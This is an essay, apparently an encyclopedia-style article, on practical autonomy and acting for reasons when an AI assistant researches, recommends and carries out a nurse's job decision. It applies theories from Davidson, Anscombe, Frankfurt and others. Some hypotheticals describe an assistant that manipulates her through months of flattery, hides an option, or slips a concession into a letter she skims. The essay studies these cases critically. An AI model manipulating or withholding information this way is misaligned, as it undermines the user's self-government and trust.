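# Practical autonomy and acting for reasons when AI shapes or carries out human decisions

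## What it means to act for a reason and to govern one's own actions

Practical autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own actions by reasons they grasp and values they hold. Philosophers of action ask how the things a person does differ from the things that merely happen to them, and what it takes to do something for a reason. Moral and political philosophers ask when a choice belongs to a person in a way that other people ought to respect. Plato and Aristotle admired self-sufficiency, a related ideal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the idea that an individual's self-government has moral weight of its own, whatever their place in society, is modern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003).

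AI has introduced a new kind of case, in which people ask a system to collect the facts for a decision, tell them which choice is best and, increasingly, carry it out. Whether the person still governs what happens depends on what it means to govern one's own actions, which philosophers were debating long before AI systems existed.

In an invented example, Ana, a nurse, has a job offer from a hospital in another city and asks her AI assistant for help. The assistant gathers facts about pay, rents, shifts and the distance from her mother's house. It ranks her options, recommends that she accept, and writes the reply. It can also send the reply from her account. If the reply goes out, did Ana accept the job for reasons of her own?

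### Having a reason and acting for it

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration a person actually acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be the minister's motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case reducing child obesity is still a normative reason for the tax but is not her motivating reason.

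The same gap can occur in Ana's case. Suppose the new post includes training in intensive care, which she has wanted for years. If she accepts because of the training, her motivating reason is also a good normative reason. But she might instead accept because she was tired and the option was marked "recommended". She would still have made the right choice, but the training would have played no part in it. Checking only whether she chose well would not reveal this difference.

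A person can also have one kind of reason without the other. Parfit (1997) imagines someone who jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The jumper has a motivating reason but no normative reason. If the canal is frozen, the jumper has a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate a jumper who has not noticed the ice. Ana would be in the same position if the hospital were about to close the ward she would join and the assistant had missed the announcement.

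Philosophers disagree about whether facts a person cannot know affect what that person ought to do. In Judith Thomson's example, a person comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence badly burns a neighbour. Thomson accepts that the person ought not to have flipped it. Many others find that hard to believe, and hold that a fact affects what people ought to do only if they know it or could know it. A third group accepts both verdicts but uses them for different purposes. Good advice aims at what all the facts favour, while praise and blame depend on what the person knew. The third view suits Ana's situation best, since people consult an assistant to bring the two verdicts closer together.

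Philosophers of action also disagree about what a motivating reason is. For most of the last century they took it to be a state of mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this is now a minority view. Othello shows the problem with it. He kills Desdemona because, as he supposes, she has been unfaithful, and he broods on her conduct, not his own beliefs. His belief explains the killing, but her supposed infidelity motivates him. So to find out why Ana accepted, in the sense that matters here, one has to ask what she thought counted in favor of accepting, not just describe what was on the screen when she pressed the button.

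Some philosophers, including John Hyman, think a person must know a fact, not just believe it, to be guided by it. Suppose someone sees a stopped clock, concludes that it is five, and leaves for an appointment. It happens to be five, but on Hyman's view that fact did not guide them, because they were right only by luck. Dustin Locke disagrees. He describes a driver who heads for the only real barn in a countryside full of barn façades. The driver does not know that it is a barn, since any of the façades would have fooled him, yet Locke thinks the fact that it is a barn may still guide him. If Hyman is right, then when an assistant invents a salary figure that happens to be correct, Ana has a true belief about the salary but is not guided by the fact.

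### Davidson: the reason as a cause

In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers from the 1960s and 1970s, Donald Davidson argues that a person's reason for an act causes the act. On his account, anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards acts of some kind and believes that this act is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, principles, tastes, a sense of duty and even passing fancies. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason" for the act, and he holds that this pair is its cause.

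Davidson's main argument is about the word "because". People can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus can supply. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. Davidson holds that only causation can account for the difference, in that Larry's desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for soda did not. Davidson's opponents have had to explain the difference in another way. Some appeal to what the person would have done in other circumstances (would Larry have gone if Gus had no soda?) and deny that the answer depends on causes.

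This matters more when reasons are easy to produce. An assistant can list six good reasons for accepting a job in a second or two, and Ana may sincerely agree with all of them even if none was her reason for accepting.

Davidson himself pointed out a well-known problem with his account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to get rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not choose to let go or do so intentionally. As Brewer observes in retelling the story, the climber had a reason to let go, but that reason is not why it happened. Philosophers call this deviant causation. It can also occur outside the body, as in an example Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett. A gunman tries to shoot a man dead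 and misses by a wide margin, but the noise sets some wild pigs running, and they trample the man to death. The gunman wanted the death and caused it, but it is very odd to say that he killed the man intentionally.

Philosophers have proposed many repairs. One requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Another requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. Someone who drops a rope on purpose would move their hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, whereas nervous hands would not adjust. Harry Frankfurt proposed looking less at what comes before a movement and more at what guides it as it happens. For the pigs, the usual remedy is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. None of these has won general agreement, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right kind of causing. Still, sensitivity and guidance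 do seem to be what the climber's movement lacks. Both ideas also apply to delegated acts, where much machinery may lie between what a person wants and what happens.

### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. In extracts that the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reproduces, someone who has knocked a cup off a table explains that they thought they saw a face at the window and it made them jump. That reply gives a cause. "He killed my father", in reply to "Why did you kill him?", gives a reason, although it too mentions an earlier event.

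A person can reject the question "Why are you doing that?" by replying "I was not aware I was doing that" or that the movement was involuntary. "For no particular reason" is an answer, though, and the act is still intentional.

An act can be intentional under one description but not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith, so his act is intentional only under the description "sawing a plank". In Anscombe's most famous example, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the water. He moves his arm to work the pump, pumps to poison the people in the house, who are running a murderous state, and poisons them to bring better people to power. Each of these reasons supplies a wider description under which his act is intentional. In a second version, the man knows about the poison but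 says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe argues that this answer would not make the poisoning intentional. She then asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by what they say about them, a question that applies to anyone who says they were only doing a job.

Suppose the assistant's letter accepts the post and also gives up a relocation payment, in a sentence that Ana skimmed. She can explain why she is accepting the post, but if asked why she is giving up the payment, she will say she didn't know she was. She sent the letter and accepted the post intentionally, but she did not intentionally give up the payment. People also sign things they haven't read properly without any help from AI, but an assistant that drafts everything makes this normal.

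Anscombe also noticed that causes and reasons are sometimes hard to tell apart, as in "I put it down because he told me to". Ana's "I accepted because the assistant told me to" is unclear in the same way. She may have weighed the assistant's advice as a reason to accept, or it may simply have prompted her to do so.

Davidson and Anscombe agree that one act can have many descriptions and be intentional under only some of them, but they disagree about what explains an act. Davidson explains it by its cause. Anscombe explains it by the order of means and ends that the answers to "Why?" bring out, together with the agent's practical knowledge, which is what people know about what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. An inquiry into delegation can use both accounts without choosing between them. With Davidson's account, we can distinguish the reason that moved Ana from a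 good reason that was merely available to her. We can then use Anscombe's question to find out how much of the act Ana can give reasons for.

### Why acting for reasons is not enough

Acting for reasons looks necessary for self-government. When the climber's hands loosen, nobody is governing them, not even the climber. But acting for a reason does not require deliberation. A nurse who finds a vein without thinking about it can still tell you why she was looking for one. Davidson would even count someone who acts "for no reason" as acting for a reason, since he takes the phrase to mean no further reason beyond wanting to do the thing. Some traditions doubt that the best action involves reasons at all. On one reading of the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Chinese text, Butcher Ding reaches perfect harmony with his work by ceasing to think about it. Still, a person who could never recognise a consideration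 as counting for or against anything would have no basis for governing their own actions.

Acting for a reason is not sufficient for governing one's own actions, however. Suppose a man with a knife tells Ana to hand over her bag. She wants to live and believes that giving him the bag will keep her alive, and this desire and belief cause her to hand it over in the ordinary way. If somebody asks her why she did it, she can answer at once, and her answer is clearly a normative reason. She meets both Davidson's and Anscombe's conditions for acting for a reason, but the robber is in control of what she does.

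Manipulation is worse than coercion in one respect, because the victim may never find out. Othello deliberates and acts on a consideration he could state, but Iago планted it. All his options are open, and he doesn't know that Iago is influencing his choice, whereas someone with a knife at her throat knows that another person has fixed her options and reasons well among them. Davidson knew that his theory left out this kind of influence. He granted that how people acquire their beliefs and desires may affect how free they are, but set the matter aside as belonging to "a different and more sophisticated level" of discussion.

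Theories of autonomy commonly set two kinds of requirement. The competency condition requires the skills of practical thought, such as judging, planning and self-control, and the absence of things that undermine them, such as systematic self-deception. The authenticity condition requires that the values and motives a person acts on be their own. A person can meet one condition without the other. Ana might plan her career brilliantly to pursue an ambition that an advertising campaign gave her, or she might know exactly what she cares about and be very bad at comparing pension schemes. In *Human Autonomy at Risk?*, Prunkl (2024) makes a related distinction between autonomy-as-authenticity and autonomy-as-agency to separate worries about AI that people tend to treat as one, including online manipulation, limits on freedom and the way preferences adapt.

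Rival accounts of autonomy differ mostly over the difficult question of what makes a value a person's own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* summarises one influential idea, Gerald Dworkin's "procedural independence", which requires that people be able to reflect on their values free from psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. Values that survive such reflection count as the person's own, whether or not they are admirable. Since outside influences shape everyone's values, the theory must explain what makes some of them unacceptable, and so why a parent's influence is usually acceptable and Iago's is not.

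The standard must also be one that ordinary people can meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of a responsible person who can speak for themselves, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody attains. It also distinguishes being an autonomous person from being autonomous in a particular matter. Some addicted smokers, for example, govern their lives in general but cannot control their smoking. Similarly, Ana remains an autonomous adult when she lets an assistant settle one question, but it is unclear whether she is autonomous in that choice. If merely relying on the assistant makes her fail a test of autonomy, asking a sister for advice should not also make someone fail it.

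### Kant's autonomy and the engineers'

The word "autonomy" has two other uses that cause confusion. For Immanuel Kant, autonomy is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. He holds that a free will can't be ruled by anything external but still needs a law to guide it, so it must give itself one. Because that law can't get its content from desires or circumstances, it must be universal, requiring people to act only on principles they can consistently will everyone to follow. Personal autonomy, the subject here, applies to any part of life, including a choice between two jobs when no duty is at stake. It also guarantees much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a person can govern herself without appreciating the difference between right and wrong. Governing herself also may not give her any better options. The corrupt Chancellor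 may be fully autonomous in the personal sense, but she would not be autonomous in Kant's sense.

Engineers use "autonomy" in another sense. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, using "intention" broadly enough to include machines. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly count a system as autonomous to the extent that it can represent, decide, plan and learn without outside control. They add that for now people mostly set the goals and the system works out the steps, as when a passenger names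 a destination and a driverless car finds the way. Such a system is independent in choosing means, whereas personal autonomy also includes choosing ends.

So when an assistant becomes more autonomous in the engineers' sense, Ana's involvement falls by definition. Whether her own autonomy also falls is an open question that no definition can answer. She might lose control of the decision, or she might use the evening she would have spent drafting a letter to work out whether she wants to leave, which only she can decide.

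### Where the assistant enters Ana's decision

The assistant first gathers the facts, before Ana has decided anything. Her motivating reasons draw on these facts, and a consideration that never reaches her cannot be one of those reasons. The assistant next ranks the options, which requires weighing pay against closeness to her mother. The weights may be hers, a guess at hers, or nobody's in particular, so this stage involves her values as well as her information. The assistant then recommends acceptance. Ana can use the recommendation to identify grounds that she then assesses, or she can simply follow it.

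When the assistant writes the letter, it takes part in Ana's action as well as her thinking. By choosing the words, it also chooses some of the descriptions under which she will have acted, as with the relocation payment. If it also sends the letter, she may do nothing that an onlooker would recognise as accepting a job. Prunkl distinguishes AI systems that people use as tools from those that take on agential roles, and Ana's assistant could change from a tool to an agential role over the evening.

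The assistant's developer partly decides how much Ana does at each point. Feng and colleagues describe five roles for a user, and argue that developers can choose among them without changing what the system can do. The same letter could go out whichever role Ana had. As an operator, she would plan everything herself and call on the assistant when she wanted it. As a collaborator, she would share the work and could rewrite the draft. As a consultant, she would give comments and preferences while the assistant led. As an approver, she would say yes or no, and as an observer, she would watch.

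Once the letter is sent, the hospital will hold Ana to it, and if the move turns out badly for her mother, her family will ask Ana to explain. She may also come to hand over many decisions like this one. Her skill at making them would then change with practice or the lack of it, which matters for the competency condition but can't be judged from a single letter.

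## Four tests of autonomy applied to the same AI-assisted choice

Ana could come to accept the job in several ways, and the hospital would receive the same letter in each case. She might read the assistant's advice, compare it with what she cares about and understand why the new post suits her. Or the assistant might have spent months telling her that she is too good for her current ward, until she came to want the move and was glad to want it. She might follow the recommendation of an assistant with an excellent record without understanding the reasons for it. Or she might be asleep, having told the assistant weeks ago to accept any post that offers intensive-care training, pays at least her current salary and is within two hours of her mother.

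Different philosophers judge self-government by different things: people's attitudes to their own motives, how they would act if the reasons were different, how well they understand what they are doing, or the plans and relationships surrounding the act. Each of these gives us a test that Ana can pass or fail.

### Endorsement

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt based a theory of the will on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Sider defines the theory's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A person's will is the desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Ana might want to feel some ambition, just to find out what her colleagues are talking about, without wanting to act on it when she chooses where to live. She would then have a second-order desire but no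 second-order volition. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton, because they don't care which of their desires moves them to act.

In *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) retells Frankfurt's central example, in which two addicts want the same drug. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. The unwilling addict wishes a different desire would move him to act, and the craving moves him as if from outside. On this test, Ana governs her acceptance if she wants to be moved by the desire behind it.

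Gary Watson asked why a desire about a desire should have any special authority. Ana might want to be ambitious and also want to be someone who puts her family first, and a third-level desire would raise the same question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Frankfurt answered in stages. In 1987 he held that people identify with a desire when they have an unopposed higher-order volition to act on it and judge that more deliberation would not change their minds. But an addict who has wearily given up the struggle fits that description, so in 1994 he added that the person must identify with the desire actively and wholeheartedly. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, argues that Frankfurt stops the regress but fails to explain what makes someone a person. Watson instead looked for harmony between what moves people and what they judge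 valuable. David Velleman replied that Watson's question applies to value judgements too, since we can ask why they should represent the person.

Another objection, more important for AI, is that somebody could install both the desire and the endorsement of it in a person. In 2002 Frankfurt accepted that a manipulator might give a person a new character, but wrote that the person would still be responsible for the choices that followed. He argued that circumstances we can't control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether natural forces or other people's designs cause them.

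Many people find this hard to accept. Watson wrote about Robert Harris, who murdered two boys after a life of abuse and cruelty. Nothing in Watson's account suggests that this past made Harris incapable of choosing, yet people who learn about it become less sure how to blame him. John Christman makes history part of the test. On his view, a desire is a person's own only if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to have it. Ana need not actually reflect this way, but the imagined reflection must be free from distortion, which rules out reflection shaped by the same influence that is being tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such historical properties to being a sunburn, because even an identical-looking burn is not a sunburn unless the sun caused it.

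The usual objection to Christman is that if others shape someone thoroughly enough, that person won't mind how it happened. His requirement that reflection be undistorted is meant to keep such a person from counting as autonomous. But to apply it, we have to say which influences distort reflection, and Gerald Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence faces the same problem.

### Responsiveness to reasons

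In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) look at the process that led to an act and ask what it would have produced if the reasons had been different. They offer this as a theory of moral responsibility. Knutzen thinks philosophers of autonomy have learned too little from the debate about responsibility, and there is a good case for borrowing the theory here. Still, someone might control an act well enough to deserve blame for it but fall short of governing their own life, so passing this test may show less about autonomy than passing the others.

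Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, illustrates what he calls guidance control with the example of a car whose steering is faulty. The driver turns the wheel to the right and the car goes right, but unknown to the driver, it would have gone right whichever way the wheel was turned. The driver could not have gone left, but still guided the car to the right. Fischer holds that responsibility requires nothing more than this kind of control. So it would not matter if Ana's assistant stood ready to accept the job if she hesitated, as long as she didn't hesitate and it did nothing.

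People have guidance control of an act when it comes from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) summarises "moderately" as meaning that the mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons and at least weakly reactive to them.

Receptivity is the capacity to recognise the reasons there are. To test it, we hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually produced the act and imagine it at work in situations where the reasons are different. The reasons a person recognises, in actual and imagined situations, must form a pattern that a suitable observer could understand. Some of them must be moral reasons, and the pattern must be "at least minimally grounded in reality". Suppose Ana would count rent against the job if it took half her salary, but not if it took two thirds. She would fail the test because, although she recognises a reason in the first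 case, nobody could make sense of the pattern.

Reactivity is choosing in line with the reasons one has recognised as good and sufficient. The weak version requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, there is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weak requirement by holding that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, even if the person finds it very hard on a given occasion.

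Fischer and Ravizza set two different standards to avoid two extremes. If responsibility required people to do otherwise whenever they had sufficient reason, anyone who knew better and went ahead anyway would escape blame. But if recognising and acting on a reason just once were enough, people whose choices made no sense at all would count as responsible.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up, and *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006) quotes three conditions for doing so. They must see themselves as the source of their behaviour, in that their choices and actions have effects in the world. They must accept that others may fairly direct reactive attitudes at them, such as resentment or gratitude, for how they use this power in certain contexts. And they must base this view of themselves,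 in an appropriate way, on the evidence. The ownership requirement is meant to exclude hypnosis, brainwashing and secret manipulation, since a person subjected to any of these might still be responsive to reasons.

Alfred Mele objects to both halves of the theory. He imagines Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years but who would run out if the house were on fire. That one reaction makes Fred weakly reactive, so the theory implies that he is responsible for staying in. Mele also imagines Phil, an otherwise ordinary adult who has come to believe that he is not a fair target of such attitudes. Phil fails the ownership condition, though he seems as responsible as anyone. Fischer replies that these are hard cases at the edge of the theory and that he could adjust it to fit them. He is willing to consider dropping the second ownership condition, which would allow the theory to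 count Phil as responsible. He could also distinguish "spheres" of responsiveness, so that reacting to an extreme event like a fire would not be enough to make Fred responsible. The theory needs this second change to handle Ana's case. Without it, she would count as reactive even if she pressed "accept" on everything her assistant recommended and would refuse only a job in a war zone.

### Ana alone, or Ana with her assistant

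To test a mechanism, we have to know what belongs to it. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean, roughly, the way an act comes about, and he relies on intuition to tell us, in clear cases, whether two ways are the same. Ana's case is unclear. Suppose she follows a reliable recommendation without understanding it, and imagine that the hospital had announced it was about to close the ward she would join. If the mechanism is Ana alone, she fails the test, because she would have missed the announcement and accepted anyway. If it is Ana with her assistant, the pair passes easily, because the assistant would have found the announcement and advised her to refuse, and she would have refused. Together they may well respond to more reasons than Ana ever did by herself.

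Testing Ana alone conflicts with the rule that we hold the actual mechanism fixed. One can still argue for it, because the question was whether she governs her actions, and software can't do that for her. The rule comes from a kind of example that Frankfurt invented. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo while a demon, Jerry Garcia, waits to force him to play if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa never does, so Garcia never acts. If Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked Zappa to play the guitar, Garcia would keep Zappa on the banjo. To find out whether Zappa's playing responds to reasons, we imagine the scene without Garcia, which is allowed because Garcia had no part in producing the music.

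Ana's assistant helped produce her acceptance. If we imagine her deciding without it, we are testing a way of deciding that she didn't use. A nurse who reads a thermometer would also fail this test, since she could not have measured the fever by touch.

Testing the pair raises a different problem. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man orders and would change them if circumstances changed. Together they respond to reasons very well, but nobody would conclude that the man governs himself. Fischer can exclude the case because the man has not made acting on hypnotic orders his own. That exclusion rests entirely on ownership, since we learn nothing about the man from the pair's responsiveness.

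Ana may go some way towards making the wider mechanism her own if she knows that she relies on an assistant, sees that doing so has effects, and accepts that her family can blame her for it. The evidence condition is harder to meet. To regard herself as the source of what she and the assistant do together, she needs evidence about the assistant, such as what it takes into account, how often it has been wrong and whether its developer has changed it lately. She does not need to know how it works inside, just as a driver does not need to understand the engine. Even if she makes the mechanism her own, she may not really be guiding what she does. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) offers a counterexample to the claim that meeting both of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements is enough for such guidance. The chip is a device against akrasia, the weakness of will in which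 people act against their better judgement.

Carolina Sartorio's account does without mechanisms, so nobody has to draw a boundary around one. She holds that the actual causes of an act include the absence of reasons against it. For example, one cause of Zappa's banjo playing is that Hendrix did not ask him to stop. But the absence of a closure announcement affected Ana only through the assistant's search, and we would still have to decide whether a cause that affects her in that way makes her sensitive to reasons.

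The most defensible approach is to keep the assistant in the example and test Ana's way of using it. Her mechanism then consists of what she asks, what she reads, when she checks and when she overrules the assistant. We hold all of that fixed, along with how the assistant actually works, and vary the reasons. Some concern the job, like the closing ward, and others concern the assistant, like the fact that hospitals pay its developer for every nurse it places. Ana can take some credit for what the assistant finds if she would notice such a fact and act on it, because her reliance then responds to reasons, but not if she would go on pressing the button.

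This approach treats human advisers the same way. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice passes if they would change doctors on learning that a drug company had paid for the advice, but a patient who would obey any doctor about anything fails, even if their doctor is good. The approach gives less definite answers when the assistant is an AI-extender, a device so closely coupled to a person that it performs part of their thinking, because there may be no separate act of reliance to examine.

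### Practical understanding

In *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, Hadisi (2024) builds a theory of autonomy from Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge. He distinguishes three levels of action. People act voluntarily if they have some true beliefs about what they are doing. They act fully intentionally if they know what they are doing, how to do it, and how it fits into a network of means and ends. They act autonomously if they also understand how the act fits with their other actions, intentions and values.

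This understanding has to be accurate, and it has to affect what the person would do if circumstances changed. Hadisi gives the example of someone who values their mental health and sees that drinking tea more often, instead of watching the news, would improve it. The understanding becomes practical if, when the tea runs out, they would go to the shop rather than back to the couch. Ana would similarly need to see how the training matters to her alongside her mother's needs. If the hospital cancelled the training, she would need to be ready to withdraw or look for another route to intensive care.

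Every level comes in degrees, which helps with hard cases. Davidson described someone who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies without any confidence that the tenth is legible. Some philosophers take this to show that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Hadisi replies that the copier knows a great deal about the act and lacks one important belief, so making the copies is largely intentional. He says something similar about a man who saves a nuclear reactor by typing ten random digits that happen to be the right code. The man knows his goal and much about the means, but he would have acted more intentionally if he had known the code.

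Hadisi assumes without argument that an intention is a form of cognition. Readers who reject this assumption can still keep the idea that autonomy comes in degrees, which he thinks other theories could borrow. On this idea, ordinary people can count as autonomous most of the time, and their half-hearted or conflicted acts can still be their own.

Brainwashing is the obvious objection here too, and Hadisi answers it with two cases. In the first, scientists control everything Mary hears but tell her only truths, including truths about what is valuable to her. Hadisi concludes that she acts autonomously, since the scientists are just teaching her. In the second, Tommy grows up on racist propaganda and gives money to a racist organisation, believing that this will protect the economy. He probably acts only partly autonomously, because he is wrong about what his donation will do.

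Mary's case resembles that of someone with an ideal assistant, and Hadisi's verdict on it is generous. If the scientists started lying tomorrow, she would have no other source to check them against. He answers that she still has the capacity to sift good information from bad but has little occasion to use it. That answer depends on her keeping the capacity, and people can lose capacities they never use. He also claims only that practical understanding is necessary for autonomy, so someone could pass his test and still lack autonomy, for instance because of external coercion.

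### Plans and social standing

Michael Bratman thinks self-government depends on how people organise their lives over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that intentions usually belong to larger plans, as when someone sets off for the pub because they have arranged to meet friends there. Some plans are policies about how to reason and act. A commitment to working hard after dinner, for example, limits what else a person can plan for the evening. In Bratman's view, these policies have the authority to represent a person's own standpoint because they connect what the person does at different times, and such connections help make someone the same person over the years.

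Derk Pereboom's four cases raise a problem for this view. In the first, neuroscientists produce a man's every decision by stimulating his brain. In the second, they program him in advance, and he then lives what looks like a normal life. In the third, he undergoes strict indoctrination as a child. In the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that if the man isn't responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in any of them. Bratman can reply that sudden interference breaks the connections between a person's plans and their past. But the programmers could have written those connections into the program. Bratman would then need a further condition on where plans come from, or would have to agree with Frankfurt that the programmed man governs himself.

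Relational accounts also consider how a person relates to other people, and Knutzen describes two kinds. Marina Oshana and Michael Garnett focus on the person's actual position relative to them. On this view, being under another's power undermines autonomy however the person feels about it, and slavery is the extreme case. Andrea Westlund and Paul Benson focus more on independence of mind. They discuss Thomas Hill's example of a wife who defers to her husband in everything, forms few interests or ideals of her own, and is proud to live this way.

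The wife's case is also the standard objection to relational accounts. She chose her deference and endorses it, so Gerald Dworkin would count her as autonomous, and denying that she is autonomous seems to invite outsiders to run her life for her own good. But people can think her autonomy is impaired without thinking that anyone may interfere. Knutzen's own theory, which centres on responding to genuine reasons and values, faces a similar charge, and he argues in reply that such theories are compatible with liberal politics.

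Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou go further in *The Intercepted Self* (2025), holding that people are partly made up of their relationships, including their dealings with technology. They also note that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position or context of its own and works entirely within its user's. If so, the power that worries Oshana and Garnett would belong to whoever controls the assistant, such as its developer or an employer that supplies it.

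### Where the tests disagree

The table gives the verdicts, using Ana's way of relying on the assistant as the mechanism for Fischer and Ravizza's test.

| Ana's case | Endorsement | Reasons-responsiveness | Practical understanding | Plans and social standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She weighs the advice and understands it | Passes | Passes | Passes to a high degree | Passes on both |
| Months of flattery have made her want the move, and she endorses the want | Passes for Frankfurt; fails for Christman if the history would alienate her | In doubt, because of ownership | Partial, depending on how much of the flattery is true | Plans: probably passes. Standing: fails if someone is steering her |
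| She follows a reliable recommendation without grasping it | Passes if she wants to be guided by it | Passes if she would notice reasons to distrust it | Low | Plans: passes if this is her policy. Standing: passes if she could question it or stop using it |
| The assistant accepts under a standing instruction | Passes if she still wants what she wanted then | Passes for the reasons that her instruction covers | Partial | Plans: passes. Standing: passes if she can revoke it |

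When Ana weighs the advice and understands it, she passes every test, even though the assistant collected the facts and wrote the letter. Help from AI is not in itself a failure under any of these accounts. The agreement between the tests depends on the facts being right. If the assistant had overlooked the closing ward, Ana would endorse her motive just as firmly, but she would be wrong about what the move would bring her, and Hadisi would have to lower her grade.

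The accounts differ most on flattery. Ana passes Frankfurt's test because it depends only on her state of mind when she accepts the job, and she accepts it wholeheartedly. Christman's test depends on how she would feel if she reread months of messages and saw how they had influenced her. She would pass if she laughed and still wanted the job, but fail if she felt manipulated. That seems the right way to distinguish the two reactions.

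Fischer and Ravizza's test is harder to apply. Flattered Ana may still respond to reasons about pay and distance, so the result depends on whether she owns the mechanism behind her choice. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports Fischer's view of two of Pereboom's cases. Fischer holds that a man does not own his mechanism and is not responsible if scientists directly stimulate his brain, but that he may be responsible if they designed him at the start of his life. Flattery fits neither case. It continues while Ana is deciding, but it works by giving her things to think about, which she could in principle discount. She has a good claim to own the result if she would have noticed that the assistant praised her whatever she did, but a much weaker one if it had learned exactly which praise she could not see through.

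Hadisi's verdict depends on whether the praise was true, so two nurses who hear the same compliments for the same months can get different verdicts. If one is wasted on her present ward and the other isn't, the first may understand her move very well, as Mary would, while the second has a false picture of what she is doing, as Tommy has. That difference is real, even though the assistant treated both nurses the same way and both might object to it. Bratman's account also has difficulty with slow influence, because a want that grows over months has time to become part of Ana's plans without breaking any connection with her past. On the relational accounts, Ana's own satisfaction doesn't settle the matter if somebody who profits from the move can steer her in a way she can't see or contest.

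When Ana follows a recommendation she doesn't understand, the accounts differ over which decision she is supposed to govern. She wants to be guided by good advice and is happy to be moved by that desire, so she passes Frankfurt's test. If she has a policy of leaving such questions to the assistant, she passes Bratman's too. Those tests apply to her decision to rely on the assistant, while Hadisi's applies to her decision to take the job, and she understands little of that decision. She is better placed than the man at the reactor, because her success isn't luck. But if the hospital cancelled the training next week, she wouldn't know whether to withdraw and would have to ask again. Ana can therefore be autonomous in relying on the assistant and much less so in choosing the job. On the relational accounts, it also matters whether she could challenge the recommendation if she wanted to. If she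 no longer forms her own views on such matters, she begins to resemble the deferential wife in Hill's example.

The standing instruction is hard to assess with Frankfurt's test, which examines a person at a single moment, because Ana gave the instruction before the assistant sent the letter. If she changed her mind about moving in between, she endorsed the desire when she gave the instruction but not when the letter went out. Bratman handles this case best, because the purpose of plans is to settle in advance what one will do later. On Hadisi's account, Ana resembles the carbon copier. She doesn't know that she is accepting a job tonight, but she knows what she set in motion and why, and the conditions she gave make the act reflect some of her values.

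But they carry only the values she thought to include. The instruction covers training, pay and distance, so on Fischer and Ravizza's test the acceptance responds to those reasons, but not to the closing ward unless the assistant stops to ask her. Schiller and colleagues discuss a definition on which an AI assistant is supposed to act in line with its user's expectations, avoid surprising the user, and ask permission before trying anything new. An assistant like that would wake Ana, or at least wait until morning. But avoiding surprises is a weaker safeguard than it looks because, as Schiller and colleagues point out, an assistant that acts for someone also helps to form that person's habits. Ana's expectations may come to follow what the assistant usually does.

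## How AI shapes the facts, options and values a person reasons from

Ana can reason well and still not govern her choice if something else has determined what she reasons from. Suppose she carefully weighs pay against closeness to her mother, but the assistant has left out a third hospital, ten minutes from her mother's house, that also trains nurses in intensive care. Her reasoning has no flaw, but she would have chosen differently if she had known about this hospital, and nothing on her screen shows that an option is missing.

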